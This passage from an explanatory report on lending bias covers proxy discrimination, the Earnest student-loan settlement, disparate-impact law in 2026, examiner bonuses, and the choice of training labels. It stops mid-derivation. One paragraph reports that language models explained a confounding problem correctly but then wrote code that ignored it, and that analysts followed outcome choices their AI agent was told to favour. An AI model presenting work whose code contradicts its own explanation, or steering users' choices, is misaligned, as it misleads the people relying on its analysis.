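The most-favourable method did much worse than in the first experiment, leaving in place two thirds of the added denials of Hispanic applicants and nearly half of those of other applicants. The method uses the model to score the same person, in the same county, as a member of the other group. When denials follow location, neighbours from the other group are denied too, so that score is hardly better. The method probably removed as many of the added denials as it did only because county is a coarse measure of location. Within a county, Hispanic applicants were more likely to live in the targeted tracts, so ethnicity still helped the model predict denials.

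The test from *What is Proxy Discrimination?* would have a similar problem here. Adding ethnicity to the model would remove only some of the weight on location, and an auditor could conclude that the remaining weight had a legitimate explanation.

Averaging worked much better, but Tenev had changed the method to suit the problem. Each applicant's score was now an average over random pairs of ethnicity and county, so location could no longer lower anyone's score. The same change would not work for the most-favourable method, because almost every applicant would look acceptable in at least one of the many counties, and the lender would approve nearly everyone. Averaging over county also discards any legitimate information that county provides about an application, and the modeller must first suspect that location is a source of bias. Tenev knew where the bias was in the experiment, but a lender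 examining its own history may not.

### Removing gender from a model of repayment

In Tenev's experiments the labels are decisions, and removing ethnicity fails because the model can still copy those decisions from the other inputs. Removing a protected attribute can also do harm when the labels record actual repayment. *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias* (Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues, 2022) compares three legal regimes using models trained to predict default on public data from Home Credit, an international consumer lender. Under a regime like Singapore's, lenders may collect and use gender. Under one like the European Union's, they may collect it but not use it in individual decisions. Under one like the United States', lenders outside the mortgage market may do neither. Prohibiting the use of gender substantially increased discrimination against women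 and slightly reduced profit.

Anton Ovchinnikov explains the reason in INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias*. Women repaid better than men with the same characteristics, but only about a fifth of past borrowers were women, so a model without gender data scores everyone roughly as a man. In an invented example, 4% of women and 14% of men with three years of work experience default, and the lender accepts risks up to 10%. A model that uses gender approves the women and denies the men. A model that doesn't use gender estimates a 12% risk for all of these applicants and denies them all.

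According to Ovchinnikov, removing gender made discrimination nearly 2.8 times as large and cut profit by about 0.25%. *AI Bias*, an account from Smith School of Business, at the university where two of the researchers worked, adds that using gender would have lowered women's rejection rates by 30 to 50% and left men's unchanged. The 2.8 figure is a ratio, so it doesn't show how large the gap was to begin with. It is also based on positive predictive value, the share of a lender's approvals that turn out to be correct. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) points out that default rates among approved borrowers can differ between groups even if a lender estimates every risk perfectly and applies the same limit to everyone. The fall in women's rejection rates is easier to interpret.

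Kelley and colleagues accept the omitted-variable explanation for logistic regression, but found that in machine-learning models the harm came from changes in the training procedure. Without gender data, modellers build and select different features, leaving out those that are informative only in combination with gender. The machine-learning models also discriminated less than logistic regression.

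They tested several remedies, including rebalancing the training data to contain fewer men or more women. With equal numbers, the estimated risk in the invented example falls from 12% to 9%, and the lender approves everyone with three years of experience. More women get loans, but so do men whose true risk is 14%, so rebalancing can lose the lender money. The most effective remedy was to predict each applicant's gender from the other features and use the prediction. Ovchinnikov says the predictions were up to 91% accurate, and that using them reduced discrimination by almost 70% and raised profit by 0.15%. *Why Talking about ethics is not enough* (de Oliveira and Ruiz, 2021) reports that an earlier version of the study found a 62% reduction and a profit gain of only 0.01%. The direction of these effects seems more certain than their size. A lender in a country that bans the use of gender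 would also have trouble justifying the use of a 91% accurate prediction of it.

Removing an attribute does not always hurt the group that the law is meant to protect. Coots and colleagues examined 79,251 personal loans from an American online lender whose model used neither race nor gender. The lender withheld its risk score, so the researchers built their own model from the same features. They used the lender's estimates of race and gender, which it had inferred largely from borrowers' names. Their model slightly overestimated women's risk, as Kelley and colleagues would predict, but underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding race and gender would have raised approval rates by 1.5 percentage points for women and lowered them by 3 points for Black applicants, whose average interest rate would also have risen by 0.8 points.

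So putting the attribute back doesn't always remove the bias either. With repayment labels, the model can then estimate each group's risk separately, which helps some groups and hurts others. With labels like Tenev's, the model can learn directly from the attribute whom the lenders treated worse, and the attribute has to be removed again before anyone uses the score.

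## Earnest: a student lender accused of copying its underwriters' judgments

Tenev had to add bias to mortgage decisions to measure how much of it a model would learn. In July 2025, Massachusetts accused a real lender, Earnest Operations, of designing a model to replicate decisions its staff had made without clear rules. Earnest makes and refinances private student loans, and from 2014 to 2020 it also made personal loans.

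The accusations appear in the *Assurance of Discontinuance*, the agreement that settled the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office's investigation. Earnest denied the allegations and denied breaking any law, but it agreed to pay $2.5 million and to change how it builds and tests its models. No court has evaluated the evidence, so everything the agreement records about Earnest's conduct is still an allegation.

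### Three stages and a human override

Earnest's automated process generally had three stages, called "prescreen decline", "quick decline" and "risk score". The first two combined models with *knockout rules*, which were minimum conditions for getting a loan. Until June 2023, for example, Earnest automatically turned away non-citizens without a green card (a permanent residence permit) before they submitted a full application. For applicants who met these conditions, the models produced a score and recommended whether to approve the loan and at what interest rate.

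Underwriters, the employees who assess applications, could overrule the recommendation. Earnest's written policy required a senior credit officer or a credit committee to approve any exception. But according to the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, underwriters changed both decisions and prices at their own discretion until 2018. They had a five-page list of factors to consider but no policy on how to weigh them. They relied partly on a theory that certain careers, degrees and jobs predicted a high income, so someone with a job at a top law firm could get a lower rate than their score alone would have given them. A single adjustment could move an applicant across the approval threshold. In internal messages, staff discussed individual underwriters' biases and worried that colleagues were misapplying the adjustments. Earnest had no standard way to record how underwriters made exceptions.

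### The model for new student loans

Earnest began refinancing student loans in 2015 and making new ones in 2019. The state alleged that Earnest designed its model for new loans, "in part or in whole", to replicate its earlier decisions on refinancing. The agreement does not describe the method. The obvious method would be to train the model with the old decisions as labels, since a new product has no repayment record. But Earnest's staff could also have written rules by hand to imitate them.

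The state's press release, *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (2025), describes the allegation more broadly than the agreement does, as training models on "arbitrary, discretionary human decisions". For the refinancing model, the agreement alleges that Earnest relied on people's discretion to choose variables and had no firm procedure for checking whether those variables predicted default. Choosing variables badly is a different mistake from using biased decisions as labels. Only the allegation about the model for new loans is clearly about copying past decisions.

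Inconsistent decisions do not necessarily produce a biased model. Suppose underwriters had reversed one in ten of the scorecard's recommendations at random. They would have approved 90% of the applicants the scorecard favoured and 10% of the rest. A model trained on those decisions, with the same information as the scorecard, would give the two groups scores of 90% and 10%, and any cut-off between those scores would reproduce the scorecard's recommendations.

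Overrides that follow a pattern are more dangerous than random ones. If underwriters often approved borderline applicants who worked at prestigious firms, and the application form lists the employer, a model will learn to favour those applicants. It will favour them every time, whereas before the outcome depended on which underwriter handled the file. The state's allegations cover both kinds of override. Some applicants with similar finances allegedly got different outcomes, which may have been chance, but applying the theory about careers and degrees would have produced a pattern. The agreement contains no count of the overrides and no allegation that they favoured a particular racial group.

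### A proxy that people chose

Until 13 September 2017, Earnest's refinancing model included the Cohort Default Rate, the US Department of Education's figure for the average rate of loan defaults associated with a particular college. It doesn't show how an individual applicant has handled debt. Each applicant's subscore for it counted towards a total score, and a higher total brought a lower interest rate. The state alleged that the variable affected both approvals and loan terms, and that it was more likely to penalise Black and Hispanic applicants than White applicants.

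The agreement does not explain the connection with race, but one would arise if Black and Hispanic applicants had more often attended colleges with high default rates. For example, suppose a lender rejects applicants who score below 60 and takes 10 points from anyone whose college has a high default rate. The deduction applies to 40% of Black applicants and 15% of White applicants. Without it, the two groups would have the same scores, and a fifth of the applicants from every college would score between 60 and 69. The deduction therefore causes the lender to reject an extra 8% of Black applicants (a fifth of 40%) and an extra 3% of White applicants. Other applicants from the same colleges still get loans but pay more.

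In this part of the case, Earnest's staff chose the variables and weights in the refinancing scorecard because they thought these would predict default. The college default rate was one of their choices, so the model did not learn to use it from biased training data. In Tenev's experiment, by contrast, nobody gave the boosted trees a list of the features associated with being Hispanic.

The college default rate may still have been a useful predictor. A lender could defend it by showing that it helped predict default among people with the same income, debts and payment history. But a graduate with a steady job may have little in common with the former students who defaulted, and in that case the deduction is a mistake. The agreement contains no evidence on whether the rate improved predictions.

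Dropping the variable in 2017 would not have removed its influence from decisions Earnest had already made. If the model for new loans was trained on those decisions, it could have reproduced part of the penalty through other information about an applicant's education. The Massachusetts Attorney General's Office mentions school rank and degree type among the inputs to Earnest's student loan models. It does not give the dates of the decisions that the model for new loans was supposed to replicate, so it is only possible that the model reproduced the penalty.

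Rejected applicants would have had trouble discovering any of this. American lenders have to give specific reasons for turning someone down. Earnest's staff chose the reasons from a drop-down menu, and some versions of the menu left out educational variables. If the real reason was missing, they picked another one, so Earnest's own record of why it denied people was unreliable too.

### What the settlement leaves unproved

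The agreement does not give approval rates by race, the number of affected applicants or the weight of the college default rate. In the invented example, the size of the effect depended on the size of the deduction, who attended which colleges, and how many applicants were close to the cut-off, none of which is available for Earnest. The state must have had some basis for alleging an effect on Black and Hispanic applicants, but the effect could have been large or very small.

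There is even less evidence on whether the model for new loans copied any bias. Finding out would require comparing its scores with the earlier decisions, and comparing both with some better measure of who would repay. The Earnest case shows that a regulator believed a lender had designed a model to imitate questionable decisions, but it does not show what the model learned. The size of the payment does not show this either, because it also covered the allegations about denial notices and immigration status, and Earnest said that it settled to avoid the uncertainty of litigation.

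The state also alleged that Earnest had never tested its models for disparate impact. The settlement requires it to test them and its knockout rules every year, and again after events such as a model update or a credible complaint from an employee. Earnest must keep an inventory of the data used to train each model. For each application, it must keep the inputs, the model's prediction, the decision, the price and a record of how staff used the prediction. If it made the loan, it must also keep the payment history. Those records would let an auditor see where underwriters departed from the model and whom they favoured. Underwriters may still use their judgment, but Earnest must document and review it.

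Earnest may not use the college default rate or school rank in any model. It must also ensure that no model replicates the old rule against non-citizens without green cards. This is sensible because a model trained on decisions made under the rule could reproduce it.

### Intent and effect in US law

Massachusetts brought its claims under the state's consumer-protection law, but several relied on a federal statute, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act. The Act, passed in 1974, prohibited lenders from discriminating by sex or marital status. In 1976 Congress added race, colour, religion, national origin, age and several other grounds.

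American law distinguishes between *disparate treatment* and *disparate impact*. Disparate treatment means intentionally treating someone worse because of a protected attribute, as when a lender charges women more for being women. Disparate impact means that a neutral practice harms a protected group more, whether or not anyone intended it to. Regulation B, the set of federal rules that implements the Act, used to cover both. Its official commentary, reproduced in NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections in Regulation B*, said that a practice with a disproportionate effect could be illegal unless it met a legitimate business need that the lender could not reasonably meet as well in a less harmful way. (NCLC is the National Consumer Law Center, an advocacy group.)

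The allegation about the college default rate was of this kind, since the state did not allege that Earnest chose the variable to disadvantage Black or Hispanic applicants. Under the old commentary, a court would have asked whether the variable had a disproportionate effect, whether it served a business need such as predicting default, and whether Earnest could have met that need about as well without it. The last question gives lenders a reason to look for less discriminatory models, as Upstart was later pressed to do.

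Models that learn bias from their labels are hard to challenge without a disparate impact claim. In the example of the two neighbourhoods, the loan officers who turned down creditworthy Bs may have been guilty of disparate treatment. But the people who built the model might not have known about this, and they left out group membership. Their intent would be hard to prove, even though the model denied Bs twice as often as the officers had.

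### Whether the Act covers disparate impact

The Supreme Court has never decided whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act covers disparate impact. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises other federal agencies on the law, gives the most detailed official argument that it does not in *Whether the Equal Credit Opportunity Act Creates Disparate-Impact Liability* (2026). The opinion relies on a test from the Supreme Court's 2015 decision in *Inclusive Communities*. Under that test, a discrimination law covers disparate impact if its text refers to the consequences of actions as well as to people's state of mind, and if covering it fits the law's purpose.

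The Fair Housing Act met the test because it forbids people to refuse to sell or rent a home, or to "otherwise make unavailable" a home, because of race and other attributes. The credit Act has no such phrase. It forbids lenders to "discriminate against" applicants "on the basis of" the listed attributes, which the Office takes to refer to the lender's reasons. The Office argues that a decision made without regard to race would have been the same if the applicant's race had been different.

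*Inclusive Communities* is a difficulty for this argument because the Court held that the Fair Housing Act's separate section on mortgages and other property transactions covers disparate impact, even though that section also lacks the "otherwise" phrase. The Office replies that the Court carried the meaning over from the neighbouring section on sales and rentals, and that the credit Act has no similar section. This is plausible, but the Office itself writes only that the Court "appeared" to reason this way.

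Supporters of disparate-impact claims have better evidence in the Act's history. A Senate committee reported in 1976 that courts and agencies were free to consider the effects of a lender's practices as well as its motives. The committee named *Griggs v. Duke Power* as a guide. In that 1971 employment case, the Supreme Court first recognised disparate impact. The Federal Reserve wrote the committee's view into Regulation B in 1977, where it stayed for almost fifty years. NCLC argues that Congress amended the Act repeatedly in that time without objecting.

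The Office of Legal Counsel answers that committee reports are not law, and that the 1976 report cannot show what Congress meant in 1974. The second answer seems weak because Congress re-enacted the whole Act in 1976, according to the CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), the rule that removed disparate impact from the regulation. The members who voted to prohibit racial discrimination in lending therefore had the committee's explanation in front of them. The first answer is stronger, because the present Supreme Court puts much more weight on a law's text than on its history. Even Winnie Taylor, who supports disparate-impact claims under the Act, wrote in 2018 that the textual analysis in *Inclusive Communities* does not support them.

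Lower courts have not settled whether the Act permits disparate-impact claims. The Office of Legal Counsel found no appeals court that had squarely held that it does, and Husch Blackwell's *CFPB Finalizes Major Regulation B Overhaul*, a law firm's guide for lenders, points out that none has definitively ruled such claims out. In 2018 the Office had informally advised that covering disparate impact was a reasonable reading of the Act. At the time, courts deferred to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear law. The Supreme Court ended that practice in 2024, so judges now have to decide which reading is best and do not have to accept the government's new one.

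The CFPB is also concerned that, in practice, disparate-impact liability leads lenders to consider race when designing their policies and discourages cheaper or more innovative methods. Opponents told the agency that disparate-impact claims are becoming more important as lenders adopt AI. Tenev's results give some support to both sides, because the model learned the bias without anyone intending it to, and the methods that removed part of it needed ethnicity data during training.

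### The 2026 rule and the lawsuits against it

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) has been responsible for most of Regulation B since 2011. It published the new rule on 22 April 2026, effective 21 July. The agency adopted its proposal unchanged after receiving about 64,500 comments, most of them opposed. Regulation B now states that the "effects test", its name for disparate impact, does not apply under the Act.

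A lender still breaks the law if it designs or applies a neutral criterion in order to disadvantage a protected group. The Office of Legal Counsel agrees that a lender discriminates intentionally if it chooses a characteristic because it believes the characteristic will correlate with a protected one.

A proxy that a model finds in training does not fit this description well. The model gives weight to a county because doing so reduces log loss, and nobody at the lender chose that weight because of who lives there. It is less clear whether the description fits if the lender then tests the model, discovers the effect and keeps using the model, since knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. A lender concerned only with federal credit law may also have less reason to run the test.

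Other laws still apply to most lenders, however, and Husch Blackwell advises them to keep testing. The Fair Housing Act still covers disparate impact in mortgages. The federal housing department has proposed repealing its own disparate-impact regulation, but that would not overturn *Inclusive Communities*. Private plaintiffs can also ask a court to reject the CFPB's reading of the credit Act. For a student lender like Earnest, which the Fair Housing Act would not normally cover, state law now matters most. Massachusetts had alleged that using the college default rate violated state law in two ways, through the federal credit Act and as an unfair practice in its own right. The new rule undermines only the first claim.

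Two groups of plaintiffs have sued to overturn the rule. The National Fair Housing Alliance sued in a federal court in Washington in May 2026. According to NCLC, the Alliance argues that the rule contradicts the Act, that the CFPB allowed too little time for comments and analysed the costs poorly, and that the agency's acting director had no authority to issue it. The Alliance did not ask the court to suspend the rule during the case. On 29 October, the National Urban League and the Massachusetts Association of Community Development Corporations sued in a federal court in Massachusetts. Rouzer (2026) announced that case in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* for NCLC, which is helping to represent the plaintiffs. Law360 reported it as part of a continuing legal fight in *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*. Both cases appeared to be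 pending in early December 2026, with the rule still in force.

### The Federal Trade Commission and the states

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the credit Act against many lenders that are not banks, also announced on 7 August 2026 that it would no longer bring disparate-impact claims of any kind. It modified the terms of three earlier settlements, according to *FTC Is Latest Federal Agency to End Disparate Impact Claims*, a summary by the law firm Cooley. The FTC says it will continue to pursue intentional discrimination in lending.

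Much of the FTC's *Federal Trade Commission Policy Statement Regarding Disparate-Impact Claims and “Unfair Discrimination” Claims* repeats the Justice Department's legal argument, but it also cites criticism of a method investigators often use when they have no data on race. The method estimates race from people's surnames and addresses, and critics say it makes many errors for racial minorities. Earnest may face the same difficulty in its annual tests, because lenders outside the mortgage market generally cannot ask applicants about race and the settlement does not prescribe a way of estimating it. The criticism is a reason to be careful with small differences between racial groups, but it does not show that large differences are just estimation errors.

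Some states are moving in the opposite direction. New York's financial regulator has reminded lenders that state law may prohibit credit decisions with a disparate impact, and Maryland added protections against discriminatory effects to its housing law in May 2026. New Jersey adopted a detailed disparate-impact rule on 15 December 2025. It covers home lending, housing and employment, and state officials have said its provisions on automated decisions apply to lenders.

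The Mortgage Bankers Association, the industry's national trade group, sued New Jersey on 3 September 2026. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes its objections. The Association says the rule lets a challenger rely on national or census figures instead of data on the lender's own applicants, without showing that a gap is large or statistically meaningful. It also says a mortgage lender would have to prove that no less discriminatory alternative exists, whereas federal law requires the challenger to show that one does. If this is accurate, the burden on lenders is considerable, because the same data can produce more models than a lender could try.

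The Association argues that the safest way to comply with the New Jersey rule would be to consider race in lending decisions, which federal law forbids. It claims that federal law overrides the rule and that the rule violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. No judge had ruled on either claim when Romero reported on the case on 4 September.

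## A British lender that measured first-loan default but wanted long-run profit

Massachusetts accused Earnest of building a model to imitate its underwriters. A lender can avoid this by training on repayment records, but it still has to decide which part of a borrower's history to predict. Default on a first loan is a convenient choice because it happens early and is easy to record accurately. *Measuring Bias in Consumer Lending* (Dobbie, Liberman and colleagues, 2021) studies a British lender where first-loan default was a poor guide to long-run profit, especially for immigrants and older applicants.

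This lender's loan examiners decided whom to approve, and the lender judged the examiners by early default. Many credit models also predict early default, so a model trained on that label could go wrong in the same way.

### A bonus that depended on early default

The lender, which the paper does not name, made small unsecured loans to people with poor credit. The average first loan was about £290 for five and a half months, at an annual rate of 663%, and 35% of first loans ended in default. After a month, borrowers in good standing could "top up" the loan by borrowing back up to the original amount. The lender's profit came largely from customers who kept doing this over the next year or two. Repayment of the original loan accounted for only about a quarter of the variation in long-run profit.

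Examiners looked at an applicant's credit history, held a short interview and decided on the spot whether to lend. They had no say over the loan amount or interest rate. They earned a salary plus a bonus, which rose with the number of loans they issued and fell with the number that defaulted in the first few months. The lender had a practical reason for ignoring long-run profit. Examiners had a six-month turnover rate of 62%, and according to a 2018 version of the paper, waiting one to two years to judge their work seemed infeasible.

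Such a bonus can lead to bias even if no examiner is prejudiced. In a simplified form of the paper's model, an examiner approves an applicant when

b × β × (expected long-run profit) ≥ t

Here b is the size of the bonus, t is the least reward for which the examiner will approve a loan, and β measures how closely short-run results follow long-run profit in the applicant's group. The examiner therefore requires an expected profit of at least t/(bβ). If t/b is £100, the examiner requires an expected profit of £200 from an applicant whose group has a β of 0.5, and £500 from one whose group has a β of 0.2. A group would have a low β if its members often missed early payments but later became good customers.

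### Finding the applicants at the margin

Dobbie and colleagues look for bias with the *outcome test*, an idea from the economist Gary Becker. If examiners hold everyone to the same standard, immigrants and natives who only just get a loan should be equally profitable. If the immigrants in this group are more profitable, the examiners have been turning away immigrants who were better prospects than some of the natives they approved.

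Average profits cannot show whether examiners hold two groups to the same standard. Suppose examiners approve everyone with an expected profit of £100 or more. If one group contains many applicants with an expected profit of £500 and the other contains hardly any, the averages will differ even though the standard is the same.

The difficulty is to find out who was at the margin. The lender made this possible by assigning first-time applicants to examiners in a blind rotation, so that strict and lenient examiners in the same branch saw similar people. Suppose two examiners each see 100 applicants. The strict one lends to 60, who eventually bring in £15,000. The lenient one lends to 70, who bring in £18,000. The extra ten borrowers were worth £3,000, or £300 each. In general,

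marginal profit = (V_L − V_S) / (B_L − B_S)

where V is the average profit per applicant, B is the share of applicants who borrow, and L and S stand for the lenient and strict examiners. In the example, this is (180 − 150) / (0.7 − 0.6) = £300. People whom both examiners would reject drop out of the calculation, so nobody has to guess whether they would have repaid.

Dobbie and colleagues extended this method to 254 examiners and 45,507 first-time applicants from May 2012 to December 2014. An applicant's chance of getting a loan was 36 percentage points higher with the most lenient examiner than with the strictest.

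The method assumes that applicants were assigned to examiners almost at random. The data support this, because lenient and strict examiners saw applicants with similar characteristics. It also assumes that examiners affected profit only by deciding who got a loan, which is plausible because they controlled little else. Finally, it assumes that a lenient examiner would approve anyone a strict one would. This is harder to check, since two examiners might weigh the same facts differently, but examiners who were lenient towards one group were generally lenient towards the others.

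### Bias in profit but not in early default

The table shows how marginal applicants from each group differed. The ranges are approximate 95% margins of error, calculated from the paper's standard errors.

| | Long-run profit | First-loan default rate |
|---|---|---|
| Immigrants compared with natives | £570 higher (± £340) | 2.5 points lower (± 22) |
| Older compared with younger applicants | £348 higher (± £320) | 14.4 points lower (± 20) |
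| Women compared with men | £10 lower (± £250) | 8.3 points lower (± 23) |

Marginal natives brought in £197 each, so marginal immigrants were worth almost four times as much. Marginal older applicants were worth about twice as much as marginal younger ones. Comparing averages would have put these gaps at only £102 and £88 and wrongly suggested a bias against women.

Another result suggests that the bonus was the cause. Taken as a whole, marginal borrowers (people who only just got a loan) brought in £334 on average, compared with £267 for all borrowers. If examiners had ranked applicants by profit, marginal borrowers would have been the least profitable.

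Dobbie and colleagues conclude that examiners showed no bias on default, the measure used to judge them, because none of the differences is statistically significant. That conclusion seems too strong, because the margins of error are so wide that large differences could have gone undetected, and the estimate for older applicants is 14 points in the direction that bias would produce. The finding of no bias between women and men is also less certain than it sounds, since the true gap in profit could be more than £200 either way.

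The profit figures leave out the cost of running each loan, because the lender did not record it by applicant. If immigrants cost more to serve, the true gap would be smaller than £570. But the extra cost would have to be very large to explain the gap, since the loans averaged £290.

Prejudice is a less likely explanation here than at most lenders, because the lender generally matched immigrants with examiners from the same background and the examiners tended to be older. The researchers found that predicted profit was £38 higher for immigrants than for natives with the same predicted risk of early default, and £24 higher for older applicants than for younger ones. Their theory requires this pattern, but the amounts are far smaller than the gaps at the margin. The comparison is rough, because predictions vary less than actual profits and marginal applicants may be unusual, but the bonus may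 not explain the whole gap.

### Examiners compared with two models

Dobbie and colleagues then trained one set of decision trees to predict early default and another to predict long-run profit. To compare the models with the examiners, they started with the applicants approved by the most lenient fifth of examiners and identified which of them each model would have rejected next. They knew how these loans had turned out, so they could compare the results with those of the next most lenient fifth of examiners, who had seen similar applicants and rejected 8.5 percentage points more of them.

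| Who chose the extra rejections | Change in default rate | Change in profit per applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Examiners | −2.3 points | −£29 |
| Model trained on the outcome shown | −4.8 points | +£38 |
| Same model without nationality, age or sex | −3.9 points | +£33 |
| Credit score bought by the lender | −0.5 points | +£9 |

The paper describes the examiners as nearly as good as the model at reducing default, but in this comparison they reduced it only about half as much. They were clearly selecting for low default, because random rejections would have reduced it by only 0.2 points. On profit they did worse than random rejections. The credit score was hardly better than chance at predicting default, perhaps because its makers designed it for the whole credit market and these applicants all came from the riskiest part of it.

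Using the profit model for all its decisions would have raised the lender's profit by an estimated £163 per applicant among marginal cases and £55 per applicant overall. The paper gives these as increases of 61% and 21%, apparently relative to the average of £267 per borrower.

These estimates are weaker than the ones in the table because the researchers had to fill in profits for people who never took out a loan. They assumed that the model predicted those profits perfectly and that examiners had not relied on any information missing from the data. If an examiner turned someone down because of an evasive answer in the interview, the model's prediction for that person would probably be too high. The checks on the model cover only people who borrowed. It predicted profit well for borrowers it had not seen in training, and borrowers with the same predicted profit brought in similar amounts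 whatever their nationality, age or sex.

### Whether profit is a good target for borrowers

In this study, profit is everything a customer paid minus everything the lender paid out. A marginal immigrant was £570 more profitable than a marginal native. By the outcome test, examiners were biased against immigrants because they denied them similarly profitable loans.

One hypothetical customer borrows £300, repays £450 and never returns, so the lender makes £150. Another tops up the loan for two years, receives £1,200 in all and repays £1,900 before defaulting, so the lender makes £700. A model trained on long-run profit would score the second customer higher, though that customer may well be in more financial trouble. The second customer may also have kept borrowing because the loans were useful and nobody else would lend.

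Dobbie and colleagues acknowledge that the effects of high-cost credit on borrowers are largely unknown and do not try to estimate them. Their results show that early default was a bad proxy for the long-run profit the lender wanted. A regulator who cared about borrowers would need a different target, such as whether people were better off a year after getting the loan, and the lender's records contain no such measure. Replacing the default label with a profit label would remove one bias against immigrants but might also put more of them into expensive debt.

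### Health costs as a substitute for health needs

The best-known case of a badly chosen target comes from American health care. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examined a commercial model that hospitals used to select patients for extra care, such as help from dedicated nurses. The hospitals wanted to find the patients with the greatest health needs, but the model predicted how much each patient's care would cost the following year. It did not use race as a feature.

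The researchers obtained the model's scores for 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at a large academic hospital, along with their medical records and insurance claims. The hospital automatically identified patients for the programme if they scored at or above the 97th percentile. At that score, Black patients had 4.8 active chronic illnesses on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. Black patients also had worse blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

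Yet the model predicted costs about equally well for both groups. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. The model would have passed the kind of calibration test that VantageScore applies to its credit scores. But Black patients cost $1,801 less per year than White patients with the same number of chronic illnesses, so an accurate prediction of cost understated Black patients' needs. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest that poverty, distrust and discrimination by doctors all reduced the care that Black patients received.

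To estimate the effect, the researchers simulated replacing healthier White patients above the threshold with sicker Black patients below it, until the patients at the threshold were equally ill. The Black share of those automatically identified rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. (These figures are often misread as the share of Black patients who get help.)

They also trained three new models with the same features but different labels. The table shows what share of each outcome occurred among the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

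| Label used in training | Total costs | Avoidable costs | Chronic conditions | Black share of top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

("Avoidable" costs are those of emergency visits and hospital stays.) Each model did best on its own label and reasonably well on the other two, so a developer could have defended any of them. But the choice of label could almost double the Black share of the top group. Doctors did little to correct the original model. They could decide whether to enrol many of the patients it flagged, but 19.2% of enrolled patients were Black, compared with the 18.3% expected if the hospital had picked at random among people with similar scores.

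The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the problem. Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions in total than White patients with the same scores. When the researchers and the manufacturer changed the label to an index of health and cost but kept the same features and training method, the excess fell by 84%, to 7,758.

A count of chronic conditions is also a proxy. It includes only diagnosed conditions, so patients with poor access to care may be sicker than their count suggests. The sickest patients also may not be the ones extra nursing would help most, although hospitals generally assume they are. The evidence that cost was a bad target is stronger than the evidence that any alternative is the right one.

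### How people and AI systems choose targets

*Measurement as Bricolage* (2025), a study of how data scientists construct what their models predict, found that they make do with the data they have and adjust the target until it seems good enough. They trade validity against other considerations, including how well a model can predict the target. This is risky because a label that is easier to predict will produce a better AUC even if it is further from what the designer wants.

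Data scientists increasingly delegate part of this work to AI. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked 11 language models from OpenAI and Anthropic to write code for predicting outcomes in child welfare, health care and employment. In each case, the code was meant to predict what would happen to someone without help, but the records included some people who had received it. A lender has the same problem if it gives payment holidays to struggling customers. Some of them then avoid default, and a model trained on everyone will rate similar applicants as safe even if the lender has stopped offering them payment holidays.

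Without guidance, the six models tested in August 2026 never addressed this problem in child welfare or health care. Five newer models addressed it in 23% of child-welfare responses and 2% of health-care responses. The rate was 78% in employment, possibly because that dataset is famous among researchers who study the problem. Many responses from the newer models described the problem correctly but then supplied code that did not correct for it.

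The newer models did much better when the request briefly explained, in plain language, how help affects outcomes and how people would use the predictions. They then wrote suitable code in 448 of 450 responses. Older models needed more detailed instructions. Zhang and Coston did not test whether the models would question a bad proxy, and their health-care task used cost as the outcome. They also cite an Anthropic experiment in which 92% of expert analysts chose the outcome measure that their AI agent had been randomly told to favour. An analyst who lets an AI system choose the outcome measure may therefore not notice a bad choice.

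### Testing a proxy against a better measure

The most direct test, which Obermeyer and colleagues used, is to get a better measure for at least some past cases and repeat the calibration check by group with that measure in place of the label. A lender that predicts default within six months could take loans made three years ago, score them using only what it knew at the time, and compare the total losses for immigrants and natives with equal scores. It would need to know which borrowers were immigrants, and it could check only people who had received loans.

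It is also worth training a second model on the better measure, with the same features, and looking at the applicants on whom the two models disagree. If they come mostly from one group, the choice of label matters for fairness even if the models have similar AUCs. A lender that randomly assigns applicants to staff can also apply the outcome test, as Dobbie and colleagues did.

Some newer methods are meant for designers who have no better measure. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases in Health Care* proposes a statistic that compares how easily a model learns from each group's data. Among high-risk patients, it showed a significant racial difference when the label was cost and none when it was chronic conditions. But the researchers tested it on a case where the answer was already known. Among lower-risk patients, it also showed differences for every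 label, so a designer might not know which warnings to believe.

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (2026) instead compares a model's performance on several acceptable proxies with its performance on something it should not predict. If a default model identified immigrants better than it predicted any reasonable measure of default, the lender would have grounds to reject it. A model could pass this test and still have the wrong target.

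A designer can also ask how wrong the proxy would have to be to change the decision. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) recommends this kind of sensitivity analysis when an evaluation depends on proxy outcomes. Suppose a lender's model gives an applicant a 30% chance of early default, and the lender will accept up to a 20% chance of never being repaid. If a fraction x of early defaulters eventually pay in full, the applicant's risk of never repaying is 30% × (1 − x), which is below 20% whenever x is more than a third. The lender may not know x for immigrants, but a few hundred old accounts would probably show whether it is closer to a tenth or a half.

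## Default is recorded only for people who were given loans

Even if a lender measures default well, it can do so only for the people it lent to, on the terms it gave them. Its past lending decisions can therefore bias the repayment record even when every entry is true.

### What a model learns from approved borrowers

Let X stand for an applicant's features. As before, Y = 1 means default and D = 1 means approval. The lender wants to know P(Y = 1 | X), the chance that an applicant with those features would default. A model trained on past loans instead learns P(Y = 1 | X, D = 1), the default rate among people with those features whom the lender approved. The wanted quantity also depends on the people it rejected:

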